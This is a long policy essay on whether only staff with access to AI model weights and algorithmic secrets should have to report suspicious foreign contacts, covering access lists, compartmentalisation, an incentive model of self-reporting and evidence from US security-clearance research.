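> Tell the security team within two working days if anyone, of any nationality, tries without a legitimate reason to get confidential information from you or a colleague, or to gain access to our systems, buildings or staff. Do the same if someone offers a reward for such help, makes threats, or asks you to hide a contact from us. Describe what the person did. If you realize only later that a contact was suspicious, the two days start then. We will not discipline you for an honest mistake. You do not have to report your own contacts with regulators, the police, a union or your lawyer.

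Illustrative clause for people with sensitive access:

> This clause applies from the day you ask to join a compartment on the attached list until six months after you leave it. Tell the security team about any partner, housemate, close relative, close friend or business partner who lives abroad or works for a foreign government. Tell us once, and again if the relationship changes significantly. Give us the dates and countries of private trips abroad 30 days in advance, or as soon as you can in an emergency.

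The relationship clause is deliberately narrower than SEAD 3. It depends on where people live and whom they work for, not on their citizenship, so it would miss a foreign citizen who lives near the office and hides a link to an intelligence service. A citizenship test would cover that person, but it could also cover most of the friends and family of an employee who grew up abroad.

Deciding whether staff should report contacts with relatives is also difficult. Under the Energy Department's FAQ, employees did not have to report contacts with family members in sensitive countries unless there were signs of foreign intelligence involvement. An AI developer with many foreign-born researchers could adopt the same rule to spare them from listing many family contacts, but it would then know less about the relatives whom a foreign government could most easily threaten.

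## Can a developer tell who has access?

If only staff with access have to report outside contacts, the developer needs an accurate list of who has access. Someone left off the list by mistake would have no duty to report a spy, while anyone wrongly included would give up privacy for no benefit. A developer can reliably list who has access to model weights once it keeps the weights on a few guarded systems. To do the same for algorithmic secrets, it first has to divide its research into compartments, which slows the work.

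### Building the list

The company starts by identifying what it wants to protect. For weights, this means finding every copy of each valuable model. At SL2, RAND accepts that researchers may have untracked copies on the company's network, as long as the company searches for or prevents copies that break its rules. At SL3, the company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't make copies of their own.

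Secrets take more judgment, because somebody has to decide which techniques count as secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave this to each company but suggest boundaries for dividing techniques into compartments. A company might separate new model designs from methods of processing training data, or research prototypes from finished systems. It could draw tighter boundaries around techniques that work in many kinds of models or will stay valuable for years. A technique that outsiders can work out from a model's public behavior may not need a compartment.

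Next, the company traces every path to each asset. There are at least six:

| Path | People it adds for weights | People it adds for secrets | What the company can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the asset itself | Staff who can open or copy the weight files | Staff who can open the source code | Permissions and access logs |
| Running code beside it | Authors and reviewers of software that works on the weights | Engineers whose training runs use the technique | Code approvals and job logs |
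| Administering the systems | Administrators of servers, encryption keys and logins | The same people, plus administrators of laptops, chat and email | Administrator accounts |
| Entering the room | Technicians, guards and cleaners | Anyone who can see a screen or whiteboard | Door records |
| Reading documents | Almost nobody, since documents don't contain the weights | Readers of design notes, test results and slides for executives | Document permissions |
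| Hearing discussions | Nobody, since people can't recite terabytes of numbers | Anyone in the meeting, on the call or at the lunch table | Meeting invitations, at best |

RAND also takes a broad view of access. At SL2, its rules for sensitive interactions cover direct access to the weights, code that can reach them, and any code or settings that affect the system's security. A programmer who maintains the login system therefore counts as having access, even if she has never opened a weight file.

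The company then assigns positions to tiers, as the SL5 Standard does with its five Sensitivity Levels. Assigning tiers by position is quicker than judging each employee separately, and it covers new hires from their first day. The list also has to record past access so it still covers researchers who change teams.

Finally, the company keeps the list up to date. Thiergart and colleagues require a review of positions every year and after any significant change of role. Yearly reviews alone would be too slow, because an engineer who joined a restricted chat channel in January might have no duty to report until December. The company can avoid this delay by connecting the list to the system that grants permissions, so that nobody gets access before signing an access agreement. Under RAND's SL3 rules, permissions expire unless the company renews them, which also helps to remove people who no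 longer need access.

If an administrator can open a server for only one afternoon, it makes little sense for her reporting duty to last only that long. The duty could instead apply for as long as she is eligible to request access. At ISL4, people in highly privileged jobs must take vacations and rotate duties, so that their replacements might notice misuse. Each replacement also gains access and should be added to the list beforehand.

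ISL4 also calls for independent assessors to test each compartment for hidden ways in, which could reveal people missing from the list. Some errors will remain. If the list at the invented company with 5,000 staff missed 50 of the 500 people with access, the company would lose about one report of a hostile approach every 20 months. It would lose more if spies learned who was missing and targeted them.

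### Why weights are manageable

The SL5 Standard makes it relatively easy to identify who can reach the weights. Every system that works directly with a protected model sits inside a Weight Enclave. The company trains, fine-tunes and runs the model there, and researchers who study its internal workings must do so there too. Staff must develop code outside the enclave, and it runs inside only after it has been tested and cryptographically signed. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to stop anyone from sending out the weights even if other defenses fail.

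The people with access are therefore mainly those who operate the enclave, approve its software or control its signing keys, and the company can list them by name. Other researchers can test new ideas on the wider SL5 Network without direct access to the weights.

For physical access, only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone, the hardened area around the network, without an escort. Each entrance has two sets of interlocking doors, identity checks and sensors that detect a second person slipping through. From these controls and the logs of escorted visits, a developer should be able to tell who was inside, but can't tell what a visitor saw on a screen.

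The standard applies its strictest duties to everyone who can enter Red Zones alone, and they may far outnumber the people who can reach an enclave.

RAND's 2024 study describes several kinds of access that differ in how much a person could steal. Under SL3, 50 people may work with the weights on an isolated network, 20 may copy them, and 100 may run their own code on them through a system that limits output. In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher may take out one gigabyte a month from a model of a terabyte or more.

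At that rate, one researcher would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to remove a one-terabyte model. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief could need only a tenth of the data or less, which reduces the time to a little over eight years. If all 50 accounts in RAND's example worked together, they could remove that tenth in two months. A single researcher with this kind of access is therefore much less useful to someone who wants the weights than an employee who can copy the whole file. A company could reasonably give her lighter reporting duties, unless she also knows important secrets.

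The three limits allow at most 170 people, or fewer if some have more than one kind of access. Some of RAND's experts strongly argued that weights could not be secure unless companies aggressively cut the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggested that companies could ease the conflict between security and productivity by building more restrictive interfaces to the weights.

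A reporting duty would be workable on either view, because the company can name all 30 or 170 people and a security team can easily read their reports. The number matters more for security itself, because each additional person gives a spy another potential recruit.

Companies may not yet limit access to weights to a small group. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. RAND warned that many existing tools, including popular software for debugging and for studying how models work, give users full access to the weights. Until a company replaces these tools, its list of people with access to weights could include much of its research staff.

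### Why secrets are harder

Many more people need to know about a model's design than need its weights. RAND's 2024 study cites researchers who look for improvements and engineers who make the model run efficiently. IT staff also know some techniques, and executives may see them in presentations. Any of these people can pass on a technique without opening a file.

Suppose a researcher explains a training method to a friend from another team over lunch. The company has no log of the conversation, and its list of people who know the method is now incomplete. It would help to have a rule that members may discuss the method only with people on the list, and that anyone who learns about it by accident must tell the person in charge of the compartment. That person can then add the friend to the list. The rule relies on employees to admit mistakes, so it would work poorly if the company punished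 them for it.

Written material is easier to track. At ISL4, a company's computers tag sensitive files and anything people derive from them, such as copies and exports. If someone pastes part of a training method into a new document, the tag moves with it, and the company can see who opens that document. But if someone types out a technique from memory, the new document does not get the tag.

People may also gain access through AI tools. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants and systems that automate research might show compartmented information to unauthorized users, a growing concern for security practitioners at leading AI companies. If an assistant can read every compartment's code, anyone who uses it may have access to all of that code, even if they aren't on the authorization lists.

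The company could make the assistant search only files that its user is allowed to open. This would not be enough if the company had also trained the assistant on secret documents, because the model might reproduce their contents without opening a file. ISL2 therefore controls the use of algorithmic secrets as training data. ISL4 bans coding assistants that run on outside vendors' systems, which protects secrets from the vendors but not from other teams inside the company.

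Telling who has access gets harder as AI systems do more of the research. Thiergart and colleagues expect protected models to design experiments and run them on the SL5 Network. An employee who reviews the results could learn a new technique before anyone has assigned it to a compartment. The developer could treat everyone who can see such results as having access until it decides how sensitive the results are.

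### Dr. Chen and the ALPINE recipe

In a scenario from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, Dr. Chen wants to know how another team's training recipe performs with different data. They use the scenario to explain what an attacker could steal at each security level, but it also shows how the list changes as security increases. They do not discuss who would have to report outside contacts, so the last column below is an addition to their scenario.

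| Level | What happens to the recipe | Who would have to report because of access to it |
|---|---|---|
| No compartments | A colleague posts it in a chat channel, and Chen saves it to her laptop | Chen, dozens of channel members and an unknown number of people with other copies |
| ISL1 | It stays in a central repository that any logged-in employee can open, and Chen reads all of it | Everyone with a company login |
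| ISL2 | Only the recipe team and people with an explicit need can open the repository, and Chen gets a summary | The recipe team and anyone else with permission |
| ISL3 | It belongs to a compartment called ALPINE, and a member writes Chen a summary without the techniques | People on ALPINE's authorization list, and those who can change the list |
| ISL4 | Two ALPINE members approve the summary, which gets a unique marker and new encryption before Chen receives it | The same people, plus those who control ALPINE's encryption keys |
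| ISL5 | ALPINE's staff work in their own sealed facility, and a security officer checks the summary before staff carry it out on removable media | ALPINE's staff, the security officer and the administrators who pass on requests |

Without compartments, the company can't list who has access, because it has no record of who has copies. At ISL1 it has logs, but it must decide whether "access" means having opened the recipe or being able to open it. The logs would identify the few who have opened it, but the duty has to cover everyone who could, because a spy could ask any of them to open it tomorrow. An access-only duty at ISL1 would therefore cover the whole workforce except employees without a login.

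ISL2 shortens the list considerably, but it relies on managers to judge who needs the recipe and how much a summary can safely contain. If the team lead sends Chen a summary that reveals too much, Chen has access that no list records. From ISL3 onward, the company's systems enforce a formal authorization list. They also raise an alert the first time information moves from ALPINE to Chen's compartment, SUMMIT, so someone can check whether the summary reveals too much.

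Chen would probably have to report at every level, because she selects training data, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count new methods of selecting data as algorithmic secrets. As a member of SUMMIT, she would have to report even if she never saw the ALPINE recipe. The distinction between SUMMIT and ALPINE would affect her mainly under a rule like ISL4's on relationships, which covers only top-sensitivity secrets. If ALPINE held such secrets and SUMMIT did not, an ALPINE researcher would have to disclose a risky relationship and Chen would not.

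Tighter compartments also create more gatekeepers. At ISL5, Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE, and her request goes through administrators who are not allowed to see technical content. A rule that covered only people who know the recipe would leave out these administrators. But they may be able to identify ALPINE's staff, and a spy could use that information to decide whom to recruit, so they belong on the list.

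### The cost to research

Formal compartments give a company a much better list of who has access, but they also make collaboration harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect little burden at ISL1 and ISL2 and noticeable constraints at ISL3. At ISL4 and ISL5, the constraints would probably change how the whole organization works. They expect protecting secrets to hinder collaboration more than protecting weights, because secrets exist in conversations and documents, so protecting them restricts more of people's daily work.

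Chen's question shows how much work compartments can add. Without them, she could get her answer with one chat message. At ISL5, she needs an administrative request, two researchers to prepare the summary, a security officer to review it and a supervised physical handover. Staff in the most sensitive compartments also can't belong to several at once, which is especially difficult in AI research because new ideas often combine work from different areas.

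Thiergart argued in the 2025 talk that the extreme compartmentalization typical of US government programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted generally agreed that strong security was necessary and expensive. They disagreed mainly about whether a particular company's secrets justified the expense.

A company could therefore sensibly stay at ISL2 and never formally list who has access to its secrets. It could still use an access-only duty by treating all research and engineering staff, and the administrators of their systems, as people with access. If these groups made up 2,000 of the invented company's 5,000 staff, they would file 8,000 harmless reports a year, instead of the 2,000 filed by the original 500 people. That is a lot of extra reporting to avoid compartments, though 3,000 employees would still be exempt.

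### What developers have done

OpenAI reportedly began to limit what its staff could see. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report from July 2025, which relied on several unnamed people close to the company. They described stricter controls on sensitive information and closer vetting of staff. The company reportedly sped up these changes after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a competing model that January.

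The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* adds, from the same report, that employees could work only on projects for which they had specific clearance, a practice called "information tenting". While OpenAI was developing its o1 model under the codename Strawberry, people on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. This rule covers conversations, through which access is hardest to track. A developer could also use a list of those colleagues to decide who must report outside contacts, though the article does not show that OpenAI did so.

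OpenAI's public statement was much less specific. According to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*, a spokesperson said the company was investing heavily in security and privacy and was not responding to any particular breach. Tenting has therefore been reported as a practice, but OpenAI has not stated it as a policy. City AM also mentioned growing friction among staff, which fits the concern that compartments make collaboration harder.

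Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which Axios calls the company's main security document. Commitments from earlier versions may no longer apply.

Anthropic kept its foreign employees off two models during the US export controls of June 2026, so it could evidently control which of its staff used a particular model, at least for a few weeks. This is weak evidence of whether it could list everyone who knew how it had trained those models.

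Nevo found that Google DeepMind's stated plans in 2025 aimed only for SL2, even for some dangerous models. RAND's version of SL2 restricts sensitive assets to relevant employees, but these can include the full development team, so the plans did not require a short list of people with access.

Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, while some of the most advanced were perhaps starting on SL4 measures and others were well behind. This was an informal judgment, and the companies may have improved their security since. If the estimate was right, most of them had not yet introduced the strict limits on weight access that would make an access-only duty precise.

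### Deciding hard cases

In borderline cases, a developer can ask whether the person could give an outsider the weights or a secret, or let someone else reach them, without help from anyone already on the list. This test is more useful than the person's job title. The table applies it to six positions.

| Person | On the list? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineer | Yes, if they can change permissions, logs or the software that guards an asset | They could let a spy in or hide a theft without ever reading the weights |
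| Executive | Yes, if they receive technical briefings or can approve access | Slides can contain secrets, and RAND's SL3 rules require a key executive to help approve full copies of the weights |
| Recruiter | Usually no | Knowing that a team is hiring does not give access, but a recruiter who knows the hidden membership of an ISL5 compartment should be on the list |
| Outside evaluator | No, if they only send questions to a model; yes, if they see its code or internal design | RAND's SL3 rules give outside security testers the system's design and code, and employee credentials |
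| Cloud technician | Yes, if they can administer the machines or enter alone; no, if they have an escort and can't read the data | Physical access can be enough to steal data, even if the technician works for another company |
| Researcher who moved teams | Yes, until what they know loses its value or a fixed period ends | Removing their permissions does not remove their knowledge |

Under a two-tier duty, a recruiter who is not on the list would still have to report suspicious contacts.

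The developer has to put the evaluator's and the technician's duties into contracts. It could give evaluators Sensitivity Levels, as the SL5 Standard does for outside developers' staff. For cloud technicians, removing the access may be simpler. RAND's SL3 rules bar third-party services from accessing the weights, and at SL4 any cloud provider would at least have to keep the company's hardware in a separate room.

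Executives would be reporting their contacts to people who work for them. A security officer may hesitate to question the chief executive about a foreign business partner or to suspend the chief executive's access. The company could send executives' reports to a board member or an outside adviser with the authority to act on them.

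## Does the wish to keep access make people report?

Any reporting duty relies on employees' willingness to report. Defenders of an access-only duty can argue that access gives employees a motive to report, because people who work on valuable secrets want to keep doing so and will obey the rules attached to the work. But wanting to keep access may also give an employee a reason to hide a contact.

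### Why access can discourage reports

A researcher signs an access agreement because she gets access in return for accepting a duty to report. That doesn't explain why she would report a contact two years later, when she already has access and could say nothing.

The company can threaten to remove an employee's access if she doesn't report an outside contact. That gives her a reason to report, but only if she thinks the company might find out about the contact.

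She can also lose her access by reporting honestly. If she tells the security team that her new partner has a brother in a foreign ministry, she gives the team a reason to suspend her that it didn't have before. So caring more about her access strengthens her reason to stay silent as well as her reason to report.

### A model of the decision

An original model with invented numbers makes this conflict easier to see. It has four quantities:

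- V is the value of access to the employee.
- c is the trouble of making a report, in the same units as V.
- d is the chance that the company discovers an unreported contact and removes her access because of it.
- r is the chance that she loses her access because of an honest report.

On average, reporting costs her c + rV and silence costs her dV. If she considers only her own interests, she reports when:

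**c + rV < dV**

Suppose V is 100, c is 2 and d is 10 percent. If she stays silent, she loses 10 on average. If r is 3 percent, she loses an average of 5 by reporting, so she reports. If r is 9 percent, she loses an average of 11 by reporting, so she stays silent. The table shows other cases with the same c and d.

| Value of access (V) | Risk from an honest report (r) | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence | Choice |
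|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 5 | 10 | Reports |
| 100 | 9% | 11 | 10 | Stays silent |
| 300 | 9% | 29 | 30 | Reports |
| 100 | 15% | 17 | 10 | Stays silent |
| 300 | 15% | 47 | 30 | Stays silent |
| 0 | Any | 2 | 0 | Stays silent |

The condition is equivalent to V × (d − r) > c, so valuing access more encourages reporting only when d is greater than r. In the table, tripling V makes the employee report when r is 9 percent. When r is 15 percent, tripling V gives her more reason to hide the contact, because reporting then leaves her worse off than hiding by 17 instead of 7.

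If the company would discover only one unreported phone call in a hundred, d is at most 1 percent, and an employee with V = 100 expects to lose no more than 1 by staying silent. The trouble of reporting is a loss of 2, so she would stay silent even if an honest report carried no risk.

The risk an employee takes by reporting honestly also depends on what she has already done. She has little to fear if she refuses a stranger's offer and reports it the same day. She has much more to lose if she has already taken the stranger's money and answered a few questions, though the company then needs her report more urgently. A spy who starts by asking for a small favor makes it riskier for her to report the contact later.

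People without access have V = 0 in this model, so they need another motive to report, such as loyalty to their colleagues, dislike of being manipulated or a wish for advice. If b is the value of that motive, they report when b is greater than c. An employer could also threaten their jobs, and the value of the job would then replace V. But the threat would not make the employer more likely to discover an unreported phone call.

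### What people with clearances report

US government employees and contractors with security clearances are the best available test of the argument, since they must report and can lose access if they don't. Much of the evidence comes from PERSEREC, the Defense Department's personnel security research center.

Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003), in *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, interviewed security and management staff at 20 agencies and held focus groups with supervisors and employees. Precise counts were not available, but the managers estimated that people most often reported on themselves, rarely on subordinates and even more rarely on coworkers.

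People in the focus groups said they would report a clear threat to national security. They hesitated to report colleagues' personal problems, partly because they couldn't see the connection to security and partly because they feared that reporting would hurt the colleague or themselves. Several found the rules confusing. These answers suggest that a sense of duty can lead people to report without much need for the threat of losing access, as long as they recognize the danger. But people were describing themselves in front of colleagues, so their answers may be too flattering.

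In two espionage cases in the study, reporting depended on whether coworkers recognized the behavior as suspicious. A coworker saw Jonathan Pollard, a Navy intelligence analyst who was spying for Israel, leave work late on a Friday with a package of Top Secret material, and reported him. Colleagues of Jerry Whitworth, a member of another Navy spy ring, saw him copy a sensitive communications line and knew that he took classified papers home. They assumed he was catching up on work, and none of them reported him before his arrest.

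A later PERSEREC study, *Personnel Security Underreporting* (Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2019), compared five sets of government records from 2014 to 2017 with the Defense Department's database of security incidents. The records covered events including arrests, criminal investigations, sexual assault allegations and positive drug tests. Between 65 and 99 percent of the events had no corresponding security report, depending on the type of event and how strictly the researchers matched the records.

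These figures are weak evidence of whether people report on themselves. About 95 percent of the 200,215 people in the data were in the military, and often a superior should have filed the missing report. For example, commanders received every positive drug test, but at least 91 percent of 64,918 positive tests had no matching security report within six months. Dickerhoof and colleagues could not tell whether commanders had dealt with the problems locally. Still, the study shows that people responsible for reporting can fail to do so even when they have the facts in writing.

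Automated checks provide evidence that bears more closely on self-reporting. The government now continuously searches criminal, financial and other records for new information about people with clearances. DCSA (2021) slides on cleared contractors list 44,000 valid alerts for fiscal year 2021, 19,000 of which needed action, and put the share "not previously known" at 43 percent. ClearanceJobs reports that about 110,000 of roughly 190,000 alerts the following year, or 58 percent, were new to the agency.

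Most valid alerts concerned crime and money, which leave records that the government can search. Even in these areas, the agency hadn't known about roughly half of the problems before the alerts. Some people may have meant to report but not yet done it, and the agency could have learned of the problems it already knew about from an employer or the police. Still, the figures fit poorly with the idea that people who want to keep their access will reliably report.

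Better detection may also make some people less careful about reporting. ClearanceJobs warned in August 2026 of a misconception that people needn't report what the automated checks will find anyway. In the model, detection encourages reporting only if employees expect to suffer for staying silent.

No such check exists for most foreign contacts. Dickerhoof and colleagues point out that no operational system records foreign roommates. Investigators might learn of unreported blackmail only if a friend mentions it during a reinvestigation. An unreported hostile approach is therefore probably much less likely to be discovered than an unreported arrest.

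### Fear of losing a clearance

The clearest evidence that people hide things to protect their access comes from research on mental health. Being treated for depression is very different from meeting a spy, but in both cases the employee must decide whether to tell a security office something private.

For *Improving Mental Health Reporting Practices in Between Personnel Security Investigations* (2017), Jaros, Tadle and colleagues interviewed 22 people, mostly security managers and policy officials from across the Defense Department. Several security managers agreed that employees feared losing their clearances, and possibly their jobs, if they reported a mental health problem. One said that "issues brew and brew" as a result.

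Some security managers shared this concern. They hesitated to enter reports in the department's central database because an open incident could damage someone's reputation or keep them out of meetings and training. One said a contractor with an open incident could not work on any contract in that part of the department. Some managers avoided creating an incident by sending information to the adjudicators through another system, though an adjudicator said this wasn't acceptable. So an employer can lose information even after an employee reports it honestly.

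Fear can also lead people to avoid things they would have to report. Defense One's *Get mental health stigmas out of the clearance process* (2023) describes an online survey by Leidos, a US defense contractor, of Americans aged 18 to 45 who were interested in applying for jobs that required a clearance. Fifteen percent said they had avoided treatment because they worried about having to report it. Forty-eight percent thought a current mental health problem would hurt their chances, and a third thought foreign citizenship at birth would.

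The people in this survey had not yet applied, so their answers show what outsiders believe about the system. But some people already in service have similar fears. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that in 2011 about 37 percent of active-duty personnel thought seeking mental health care through the military would probably or definitely damage a career. According to *Alcohol Use and Operational Readiness in the U.S. Active-duty Military*, a research review, worry about one's career is the strongest predictor of reluctance to seek treatment.

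*Barriers and facilitators for treatment-seeking for mental health conditions and substance misuse* found an even closer match to the model in military focus groups. An air force participant said that people with these conditions aren't allowed to fly, which is what they love most about the job, "so, they postpone seeking treatment." A researcher who loves working on the most advanced AI models might similarly postpone telling her employer about a troubling friendship.

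### How often a report costs someone access

There is no official figure for the chance of losing a clearance after honestly reporting a foreign contact. Several related published figures differ by a factor of more than 100. The first two rows of the table come from Jaros and colleagues. The others come from Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, which compiles official statistics and was published on a job site for people with clearances.

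| Official figure | Share | Why it differs from the risk of reporting a contact |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports that led to immediate suspension of access, 2010–15 | 25% | Most concerned misconduct, crime, drugs or alcohol |
| Incident reports that had ended unfavorably, 2010–15 | 17% | The same, and another 10% were still open |
| Cases with psychological issues that ended in denial or revocation, 2012–18 | 0.8% | They concerned health, often alongside other problems |
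| All Defense Department cases that ended in denial or revocation, 2021 | 0.2% | Many of these people may have had nothing to report |

The incident figures cover 295,674 reports but do not separate self-reports from reports by others. Security managers classed only 2 percent of the incidents as foreign influence. They also kept milder mental health reports out of the database, and may have done the same with ordinary foreign friendships. An honest report of a foreign contact is therefore probably much safer than the 17 percent figure suggests.

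A suspension is a serious loss even if the employee eventually gets her access back. The median closed incident took 118 days to resolve, and many suspended employees spent that time on administrative leave. An employee who is away from a research team for four months could lose her part in a project, and she would reasonably count that as part of r.

Officials try to reduce this fear by citing much smaller numbers. DCSA (2024) tells people with clearances that losing one over a psychological condition alone is extremely rare. Aker reports in *Get the Facts About Mental Health and Security Clearances* that the agency examined more than 7.7 million cases from 2013 to 2023. In 1,165 of them, someone with psychological concerns and other problems was denied a clearance or lost one. None of these decisions was based solely on the person seeking care.

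That is about 0.015 percent of all cases, but most of the 7.7 million people presumably had no psychological issue to report. Someone deciding whether to report needs the rate among people like her. The earlier figures from Jones come closer to that. Of 46,985 cases with psychological issues, 392, or 0.8 percent, ended in denial or revocation. That rate is still low, but it is 50 times the rate for all cases in the same data.

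Foreign influence also seems to be an uncommon reason for losing a clearance. In a set of 486 contractor denials from 2017, 33 cited foreign influence and 378 cited money. Six of 114 suspensions that year cited foreign influence. A denial could cite more than one reason, and neither count shows how many people had reported foreign ties and kept their clearances.

The penalty for hiding something is equally hard to measure. ClearanceJobs says that people can overcome the vast majority of problems that alerts reveal, but that a failure to disclose is difficult to overcome. Of the 486 contractor denials, 102 cited personal conduct, which includes lying to investigators but also other behavior. Jones notes that there are no published data on whether people lose clearances more often for what they did or for concealing it.

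All these figures may be unreliable. According to Jones, GAO checked 305 clearance statistics for one quarter of fiscal year 2024 and found 63 percent of them inaccurate or incomplete. GAO recommended that ODNI start assessing the reliability of the data agencies submit.

Employees probably overestimate the risk of reporting honestly, and they act on the risk they perceive. A company that treats employees fairly when they report could still receive few reports if its staff expect to be treated unfairly.

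### Incentives at an AI developer

The wish to keep access could give staff at an AI developer less reason to report than it gives government staff. An open incident in the Defense Department's database can prevent someone from getting a job at another agency, so losing a clearance can damage a whole career. A researcher who loses access at one AI company could join a rival, which might never learn why she lost it. However, she would lose much more if her unfinished work existed only inside a compartment, or if rival companies shared information about staff they had suspended.

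The company is also less likely to discover a contact that she hides. Unlike DCSA, it has no power to search government records, and California's rules make it hard to keep outside investigations of employees confidential. Surveillance under ISL4 would raise the chance of discovery, d, only for staff who handle critical secrets.

Honest reporting could also be riskier at an AI company than in the clearance system. An independent legal office at the Defense Department reviews the government's reasons before a contractor loses a clearance, according to ISOO's 2026 minutes. Most private employees have no comparable right to a hearing over access to a company's systems. A researcher may therefore have to trust a security team that can suspend her on suspicion and has little reason to take chances.

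Foreign-born researchers may be the most afraid that reporting will lose them their access. In June 2026, export controls ended access to two models for Anthropic's foreign employees, regardless of their conduct. After that, a researcher might hesitate to give an employer a list of relatives abroad, even if the company promised to judge each case on its merits.

These differences make it risky for a developer to rely on the wish to keep access, so staff with access, like everyone else, need to believe that reporting is useful and safe. The differences don't weaken the other reasons for an access-only duty, such as the greater harm that people with access could do.

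### Who gets onto the list

Requiring only people with access to report contacts also affects who wants access and whom managers give it to. If membership in a codeword compartment becomes a mark of importance, people may ask to join for the status or to avoid being left out of interesting meetings. They would value their access highly without needing it for their work. More people could then reveal the company's secrets, and the model doesn't show that they would report their contacts.

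Managers have reasons to put too many people on the list. Giving a whole team access saves them from arguing over each request, lets colleagues cover for each other and can serve as a reward. Suppose 500 of the invented company's 5,000 staff need access, and managers add 250 who don't. If each person files four harmless reports a year, the security team would receive 3,000 instead of 2,000. Spies would also have 250 more people worth recruiting.

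A manager can wrongly leave a valued researcher off the access list to spare her from reporting outside contacts. Suppose he needs her advice on a secret training method, but she travels often and has family in three countries. He might describe the method to her in a meeting without adding her to the list. She would then know the secret but have no duty to report her contacts.

The company can discourage both mistakes by having someone outside the team approve each name and record the task that requires access. It can also ask members of a compartment whom they regularly consult about its work. Managers should face the same consequences for sharing secrets with someone off the list as for adding someone who doesn't need access, because if only one mistake is penalized, they will tend to make the other.

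Some researchers may decline access to avoid having to report outside contacts. The nearest evidence is again about mental health. Georgetown Security Studies Review argues that distrust of investigators leads some people to hide problems when they apply for national security jobs and others not to apply. It doesn't say how many people do either.

At an AI developer, the people most likely to decline access would be those with the most to disclose, including researchers with large families abroad. Their absence could make the reporting duty look successful, because the remaining staff would have fewer foreign ties to report, even though the company might have lost some of its best candidates for the work. The company could detect this by anonymously surveying people who turn down access about their reasons.

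Others may accept access and avoid reportable contacts instead. A researcher might skip dinner with a foreign colleague because she doesn't want to fill in a form about it. This reduces her exposure to spies, but she also loses friendships and ideas, and the company's reporting statistics don't show any of this.

### Making honest reports safer

In the model's example, an employee with V = 100 stays silent when r is 9 percent and d is 10 percent. The company could get her to report by raising d above 11 percent or lowering r below 8 percent. Raising d means watching employees more closely or punishing silence more often. Lowering r is less intrusive and helps the security team hear about contacts that surveillance would miss.

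One way to lower r is to let an employee first describe a contact to an adviser who has no say over her access and who helps her decide whether she must report it. NRC allows something similar for health. Its staff need not report contacts with the employee assistance program that involve only assessment or referral to another provider, but they must report most treatment that follows.

The US Army began testing a confidential alcohol treatment program in 2009. The review of alcohol use in the military says that soldiers used confidential treatment when it was available, but the Army never expanded the pilot widely, for unknown reasons. This suggests that confidentiality can bring people forward. It is less certain that it would get people to report foreign contacts, because an adviser could not promise complete secrecy. For example, the adviser would have to tell the security team if a spy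 already had a company secret. The company should explain such exceptions before the conversation starts.

The company could also rule out automatic suspension. Someone who reports that a stranger offered her money has given no reason to doubt her, and immediately suspending her access would discourage her colleagues from reporting. The security team could suspend access only to the compartment at risk, and only if it identified a specific danger. A senior person outside the team could review the decision within, say, five working days. The employee would keep her pay and do other useful work in the meantime.

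Some reports will reveal a real danger, and the company needs options besides ignoring it or removing the employee. The Defense Department grants conditional eligibility to people whose risk it can manage with specific safeguards. According to Jones, this option covers problems such as debt and alcohol but not foreign influence. An AI developer could create a similar option for foreign ties. For example, an engineer whose brother came under pressure from a foreign government could keep doing most of his work but need a second person's approval to copy weights.

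People who have already made a mistake also need a reason to come forward. The company could promise not to dismiss anyone who reports a small favor or an inappropriate gift. Suppose this lowers r for such a person from 40 percent to 5 percent, with V, c and d as before. The expected loss from reporting would then fall from 42 to 7, below the 10 from staying silent. The promise should exclude people who knowingly sold secrets. It should also cover only reports made before the company discovers the contact, because otherwise employees could safely wait until they were caught.

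Finally, the company could tell its staff each year how many people reported contacts, how many lost access even briefly, and how long decisions took. It would have to combine categories so that nobody could identify an individual. Contractors still lack some of this information about government vetting. ClearanceJobs reported in September 2026 that they were pressing DCSA for figures on the types of alerts and how long it takes to resolve them.

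Figures showing that few people lost access after reporting honestly might reassure employees who overestimate the danger. A DCSA official told Aker that supervisors and security managers say people become less apprehensive about their clearances after reporting their conditions. If the figures showed that many honest reporters had lost access, publishing them would confirm employees' fears, and the company would have to change how it treats reports before it could expect more people to come forward.

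## Whom do hostile recruiters approach?

The more often spies approach people without access, the larger the gap an access-only reporting duty leaves. The best evidence would be a count of hostile approaches at AI developers, sorted by whether each target had access, but nobody appears to have published one. The available evidence is indirect and consists of counts from other fields, histories of known spies, and a few thefts and alleged thefts at AI companies.

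### Reports from US defense contractors

In January 2026, DCSA published figures on how foreign intelligence services try to collect information from companies with classified contracts. The most common method was sending a résumé, at 28 percent of reported attempts. An agency official said the front line now included "the inbox and the HR department." Another 21 percent of attempts were approaches to experts, such as offers of paid consultations, and 16 percent used partnerships or supplier relationships.

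These figures sort attempts by method, not by the target's access, but the method is a clue to access. A résumé usually goes to a recruiter or hiring manager, and a business proposal to someone in sales or purchasing. An expert is more likely to know secrets. If all the résumés and business approaches went to people without sensitive access, and everything else went to people with it, 56 percent of attempts would reach people with access, close to the 60 percent assumed for the invented company with 5,000 staff. This is a rough guess because some hiring managers run secret projects and some of the other attempts probably went to general inboxes.

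Someone who submits a false job application is trying to get into the company or learn about its work, not to recruit an employee. The company recruiter who reads the résumés may be the only person who could notice that three applicants list the same nonexistent employer. A rule that mentions only requests for secrets would not clearly require her to report this. A developer that wants such reports should tell its hiring staff what a suspicious application looks like.

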